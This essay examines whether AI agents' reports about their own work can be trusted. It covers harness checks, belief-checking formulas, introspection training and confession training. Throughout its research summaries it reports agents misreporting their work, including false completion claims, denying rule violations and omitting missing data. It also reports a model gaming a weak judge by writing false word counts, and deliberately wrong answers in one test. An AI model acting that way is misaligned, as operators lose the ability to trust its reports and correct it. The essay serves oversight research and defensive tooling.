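None of these experiments shows that an agent answers "Where was I?" by introspection. An agent usually doesn't need to introspect, because the answer is in its context. An agent that reads "25 of 40 files copied" in a summary and repeats the number is doing the same thing as a person who reads the summary.

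Introspection couldn't correct the number either. Once the summary has dropped the error messages about the two failed copies, the activations contain no information about them, so neither introspection nor a probe could recover it. The agent would have to list the folder to get the correct number.

Introspection could add information about how the model handled the text. An operator might want to know whether an error message influenced the agent's choice of command, or whether the agent deleted a file because of an instruction in a web page. The transcript shows what the model received and what it did next, but not whether the text influenced the action.

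The studies above suggest how to test an agent's answers to such questions. Researchers could keep the text of a run fixed, alter the activations for an error message so that it no longer affects the next command, and then ask the agent whether the message influenced that command. An agent with access to its own processing should change its answer, whereas one that only rereads the transcript and gives the most plausible explanation would answer the same way with or without the alteration.

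## Can the answers be made more reliable?

The file-copying agent could correct its count by looking in the folder, but not through honesty or introspection. In other cases, the model has the right information but leaves it out of its report, and training might change that. Anyone who runs an agent can add checks, but training is mostly up to the model's developer.

### What software can supply without asking the model

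The harness runs the agent's commands, so ordinary software can answer many questions about the work:

| Question | Where software finds the answer | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Which files changed? | A comparison of the folder before and after | Whether the changes do what the user wanted |
| Did the tests pass? | The result that the test program returned | Whether the tests cover the claim |
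| Is the fix live? | The version number of the program now running | Whether the fix works |
| Did every tool call return a result? | The harness's list of calls and replies | Whether a missing result matters |
| How many tokens has the task used? | The harness's own count | How many more it will need |

A simple automated check could have caught some of the false reports that Yang and colleagues collected, but not others. In one session, an agent uploaded a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy, but it was still running an older version, which software could have discovered by comparing two version numbers. In another session, an agent tested a plugin with a simulated client and assured the user that it would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt. The test had passed, so the record of test results was correct. Someone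 had to notice that the test never used the real service.

Of the 339 false or unsupported claims, 45 misreported a number, an action or the result of a check, and software could probably catch many of those. Another 71 were assurances that a program would handle a situation it didn't handle. To catch those, someone has to read the code or run it in that situation.

It also helps to check claims of completion first. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compared final reports with the recorded work. Nine reports contradicted the records, and all nine claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted that it had failed or finished only part of the work. Advani's agents were also right every time they reported failure. In one of the nine false reports, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a file that differed from every version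 it had run. A harness can catch this by comparing the delivered file with the one the agent tested.

Something other than the agent should compare its report with the activity log. *The Agent Knew* (2026) found that showing the agent the true log before it wrote its report lowered the rate of one kind of false report only from 80% to 71%.

Having the agent fill in a form doesn't solve the problem either. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, Rocchia (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a set of 100 logs in which a tool had accepted a query but never returned the data. Each log ended with a user's question that only the missing data could answer. The model had to answer and then fill in a structured record with a section for anything unresolved. In 71 of the 100 records, and in 70 when Rocchia repeated the test, the model wrote that nothing was unresolved.

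The record also added nothing to the answer it came with. In the repeat, all 30 records that mentioned the missing data came with answers that mentioned it too, and 70 answers left it out with no mention in a record. Adding "Be honest in your response" to the prompt, without any form, reduced the number of answers that left the problem out from 73 to 9. But most of the answers that did mention the missing data still relied on the old data.

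When Rocchia asked directly whether any tool call had left data missing, the model answered yes for all 110 logs he tried, and all of them did have missing data. This suggests that a direct question works much better than a form, but a model that always answered yes would have scored the same. Software can find a call without a reply in the harness's list, without using a question or a form.

Strict checks can also flag reasonable claims. In one of Yang and colleagues' sessions, an agent reported that an installation command had created a certain file. The file hadn't existed before, the command had succeeded, and the command normally creates that file. The human annotators accepted the claim, but the automatic detector flagged it because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. Listing the folder would have shown whether the file was there.

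### Choosing what to check

An agent can list a folder before every deletion using almost no time or resources. Other checks are slow or use up a limited number of requests, so the agent has to choose which ones to run. In *Ask the World Before Acting*, Song and Cai (2026) studied this choice in three simulated environments where every check uses a step the agent could have spent on the task.

The agent keeps a list of beliefs, such as whether a tool is available or a door is open, and a check reveals the true value of one of them. Before each action, their system, EnvProbe, gives every belief a priority:

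priority = c + d + s + u.

Each term lies between 0 and 1. c is the belief's importance to the task, d is how closely the planned action depends on it, s grows with the estimated time since the last check and reaches 1 after ten steps, and u is 1 minus the agent's stated confidence. If the belief with the highest priority reaches a threshold and the agent has checks left, the agent checks that belief and makes a new plan. Otherwise it carries out the planned action.

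Suppose the agent is 90% sure that a tool is available. The tool is essential to the task (c = 1), the next action uses it (d = 1), and the last check was six steps ago (s = 0.6). The priority is 1 + 1 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 2.7. With a threshold of 2.5, the agent would check the tool even though it is fairly confident.

An agent that checks only the answers it is unsure about will miss any mistakes it made confidently.

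Song and Cai distinguish two types of belief. Procedural beliefs concern facts such as which tools are available and which subgoals are complete. These facts mostly change because of what the agent does, so its own history helps predict which beliefs are out of date. Spatial beliefs concern the positions of objects, doors and paths, which may change without the agent doing anything, and its history is then little help in deciding where to look.

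With GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, EnvProbe helped more with procedural beliefs than with spatial ones. At the end of a run, 43.1% of procedural beliefs were correct with EnvProbe, compared with 31.3% when the agent checked at regular intervals. For spatial beliefs, the figures were 34.1% and 30.3%.

More accurate beliefs didn't always lead to more completed tasks. When Song and Cai left the agent's stated confidence out of the formula, the share of correct procedural beliefs rose to 48.8%, but the agent completed only 8.2% of tasks instead of 20.5%. They explain such results by the steps that checks take away from the task. If an agent has H steps, uses P of them for checks and needs K useful actions, then

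chance of success ≤ η × (H − P) / K,

where η is the highest chance that any one action is useful. With 30 steps, 15 checks, 20 useful actions needed and η = 0.8, the limit is 0.8 × 15 / 20 = 60%. Better beliefs can raise η, so a check may still pay for itself. It is not obvious that this explains the drop, though. Leaving out a term lowers every priority, so with the same threshold the agent should check less often, not more.

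The evidence that checks help at all is weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports a substantial improvement over agents that never check, but the main comparisons are with regular checks. The one score listed for an agent that never checks, 38.7% on spatial beliefs, is higher than EnvProbe's. These scores may come from different sets of runs, because another method is listed with both 35.2% and 30.3% on the same environments. In the procedural environment, where the gain was largest, no checks were recorded as correcting a wrong belief. Song and Cai attribute this to a limitation of their scoring program, but how the checks produced the gain remains unclear.

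The formula is still a sensible starting point for a harness, particularly its first two terms. Without either of them, EnvProbe's procedural accuracy fell to the level of regular checks or below. A harness built this way would check the facts that the next important action depends on, however confident the agent is.

### Training a model to report its internal state

Some questions can't be answered from a record, so it would help if models answered more accurately on their own. Training them to do this requires questions whose answers a program can verify. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) found a source of such questions inside the model.

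Proprioception is the sense that lets people know where their limbs are without looking. A person's report of where their arm is can be checked against the arm, unlike a description of their thoughts. Geiping's equivalent is a language model's trained ability to report internal facts that an observer with full access to the model can measure.

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts". Their layers contain many small sub-networks, and a router selects a few of these experts for each token. One of Geiping's questions is which expert a given layer ranked highest for a given word. Text alone doesn't normally reveal this, and in a model with 256 experts per layer, a random guess has a 1 in 256 chance of being right. Most of the experiments used a smaller model, LFM2.5, with 32 experts per layer.

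Other questions concern the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. One asks for their entropy, a measure of how undecided the model was:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each possible token. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one token is certain, it is 0.

The correct answers change during training, because each update to the model's weights can also change its routing. Answers recorded earlier would describe an earlier version of the model, and the current version could learn them only by guessing from the text. Geiping therefore takes each correct answer from the same computation that the training step uses. The model first practises on fixed templates, then answers in conversations it has generated itself.

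This table compares the trained model with random guessing and with a lookup table, which gives the most common training answer for the same token, layer and type of question:

| What the model had to report | Random guess | Lookup table | Trained model | Trained model where the lookup table was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top expert in a layer | 3.1% | 19.0% | 62.8% | 44.7% |
| The top expert's share of the routing weight | 1.0% | 5.6% | 8.4% | 11.8% |
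| The likeliest next token, other than the one that followed | under 0.01% | 14.1% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| The entropy of the next-token probabilities | 5.6% | 21.8% | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| The probability of the next token, as decoded from an earlier layer | 1.0% | 76.5% | 78.1% | not given |

The trained model scores highest in the last row, but the lookup table does nearly as well there, so the model learned very little beyond which answer usually goes with which token. It learned much more than that for the top expert and for entropy.

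But the lookup table uses only the token, not the sentence around it, so a model might still learn to infer the routing from the whole text without observing its own router. For questions whose correct answer changed during training, the model mostly gave the new answer, so it wasn't just repeating an old association between text and expert. Geiping also altered the routing directly. Accuracy fell but stayed well above chance, except when a completely random expert replaced the top one.

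The model failed the strictest test. When two experts are almost tied, tiny rounding differences can decide which one ranks higher. These differences depend on whether the software processes one text at a time or several together, so the same text can have different correct answers. The model usually named one of the two experts but could only guess which one ranked higher. It would also be useful to test how well a separate model could learn the same answers from the text, since Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel found that simple classifiers could match the models in the neurofeedback experiment.

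### Does this training carry over to other questions?

The routing skill carried over to situations that differed from training. The model could still answer when more turns separated the question from the word it asked about, and when that word was part of the model's answer to an earlier routing question. Other model families also learned the skill, with varying success.

But these questions are all of the same kind. Geiping also ran a version of Lindsey's test, which asks a model whether someone has injected a concept into its activations. The original LFM2.5 never reported an injection. After training on next-token questions, it reported one in 20.6% of trials with an injection and 34.9% of trials without, so it had become more likely to report an injection but no better at detecting one. Its ability to predict its own behaviour hardly changed.

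The training also did not make the model more honest. On a test of honesty, LFM2.5 scored 76.3% before training and between 76.7% and 77.9% after the conversational stage. It did claim human attributes, such as having a body, less often.

Some versions lost other abilities, although the abstract describes capabilities as unaffected. Training on four kinds of routing question lowered accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 87.8% to 77.0%. The version trained to report on earlier layers dropped from 68.5% to 39.0% accuracy on trivia questions, and its confidence became a much poorer guide to whether its answers were right. Geiping attributes the losses in capability to training settings that he could improve.

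Geiping didn't test reports about tasks, and there is little reason to expect a direct benefit to them. Knowing which expert processed the word "file" doesn't help an agent count copies. His method might transfer to tasks better than the skill does. A harness can record how many files an agent opened and which commands failed, so researchers could use it to generate many task questions with verified answers, then train a model on some types of question and test it on others.

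An agent may not need training to report the internal facts correctly. Geiping points out that developers could give agents a tool that looks up such facts about their own model, though few do.

### A separate reward for an honest report

Agents sometimes misreport facts that are plainly in their context. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined the final reports of agents that had broken a rule during a task. Gemma 4 26B falsely reported that it had complied in 12 of 20 such runs, while Qwen 3.8 27B did so in none of its 10. Honest reporting therefore seems to depend partly on how developers train a model.

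OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train for reliability directly. After the model answers, a system message asks for a second output, the confession. In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and names anything it was uncertain about. A separate judge model grades the confession on how complete and accurate it is.

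The model receives separate rewards for its two outputs, one for the answer's correctness, helpfulness and so on, and one for the confession's honesty alone. Suppose the model cheats on a programming test and receives the full reward of 1 for passing. If the same grader also read an admission of cheating, the model might lose that reward and learn not to confess. With separate rewards, it keeps the 1 whatever it confesses, and an honest confession earns up to 1 more.

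A model could still try to earn the second reward with a convincing lie. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty is usually easier. If a denial fools the judge half the time, its average reward is 0.5, so an honest confession gets a higher average reward whenever the judge accepts more than half of such confessions. A model that has cheated can show exactly how, and a judge can verify that one fault more easily than it can search a whole answer for faults.

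An experiment with a weak judge supports this argument. The model had to write texts in which every sentence had a set number of words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write the required number after each sentence, whether or not the sentence had that many words. As training went on, the judge graded the answers less accurately. But the confessions, graded by the same judge, became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed to nearly all its failures.

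The argument is weaker when the model reports no faults. A judge can check "I wrote 12, but the sentence has 20 words" by counting the words in one sentence, but to check "I followed every instruction" it has to go through the whole answer again. If a model became good at predicting which faults a judge would overlook, it could gain by leaving those faults out of its report.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then didn't confess in 4.4% of all its answers. Among the answers that broke an instruction, the share without a confession depends on how common such answers were. It would be 8.8% if the model broke an instruction in half of its answers, and 22% if it did so in a fifth.

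Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. The training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had behaved badly, it became considerably more likely to name the behaviour and count it as a failure to follow instructions. It became less likely to do so in one test, which gave it a reason to answer questions wrongly on purpose. After training, the model often admitted that its answers in this test were wrong but didn't explain why it had given them.

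### Mistakes that a confession can't reveal

OpenAI found that the model failed to confess mainly when the instructions were ambiguous or it hadn't realized its mistake. This is a serious gap for agents, because if the file-copying agent has lost the error messages, it can honestly report that it copied 25 files even if some copies failed. Barak and colleagues suggest that a model may confess more accurately about its own work than about another model's because it can draw on the activations from that work, but they hadn't tested this. A model can draw on those activations only while the work is still in its context.

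Barak and colleagues also warn that a confession may cover only what people thought to ask about. A model's written reasoning can reveal an unexpected problem because nobody prescribes its contents. They see confessions and written reasoning as complementary.

There is some evidence that honesty training carries over from short questions to long tasks. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) took models that had learned to admit factual mistakes in simple question answering and tested them on tasks of 20 to 150 turns. The system prompt gave the models a hidden objective along with the normal one. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the models also learned to admit such objectives. But the objective was written in the prompt, so the models only had to disclose something they could read, not discover an error.

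A model may also confess to something that isn't true. In *"Did you lie?"* (2026), a Llama model admitted to four traits it hadn't been trained to have, such as inventing citations, in answer to 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so for at most 2.5%. An operator should therefore check the record after a confession rather than treat it as proof of a violation.

Even with separate rewards, confession training changes the weights the model uses for its ordinary tasks, so it might affect its performance on them. *Split Personality Training* avoids this risk by training honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software switches on only for the report.

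### Checking before the agent deletes 40 files

The operator of the file-copying agent can combine these methods. Before deleting anything, the operator needs to know which originals have no identical copy in the new folder, and should ask the agent to list them by name. "Have you finished copying?" is too vague, and a count can mislead because the 40 files in the new folder might include an empty one left by a failed copy.

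Software can produce this list without the model. It computes a checksum, a short code derived from a file's contents, for every file in both folders and lists the originals whose checksum has no match among the copies. If the agent's summary reads "25 of 40 files copied" but the list contains 17 names instead of 15, the summary is wrong. The harness puts the list into the context and removes the line with the wrong count.

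The agent copies the missing files, and the harness runs the comparison again. If two names remain on the list, the harness can search the complete transcript for the error messages that the summary left out and give them to the agent. Suppose the messages show that the agent didn't have permission to read those two files. The operator grants it, the agent copies the files, and the list is empty.

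No list shows whether anyone still needs the files in their old location, so the harness asks the agent in a turn used only for that question: "Does any program still read from the old folder? Name the file and line, or give the search you ran." Asking separately avoids the main problem with standing instructions to report, which is that models often failed to follow them even with reminders. Asking for evidence gives the harness something to compare with the record.

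If the agent answers that line 12 of a monthly script reads from the folder, software can check that line. A person then has to decide whether to update the script or keep the originals. If the agent answers that nothing uses the folder, there is no line to check, so the harness checks the transcript to see whether the agent searched and which folders it covered. A search of the agent's own project folder can't rule out a script on a colleague's machine, so the operator may have to ask the colleague.

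The harness blocks the delete command until the list is empty and someone has settled the question about the script. It then compares the checksums again, in case someone has edited an original, and deletes the 40 files by name. Deleting the whole folder would also destroy any file added since the copying began.
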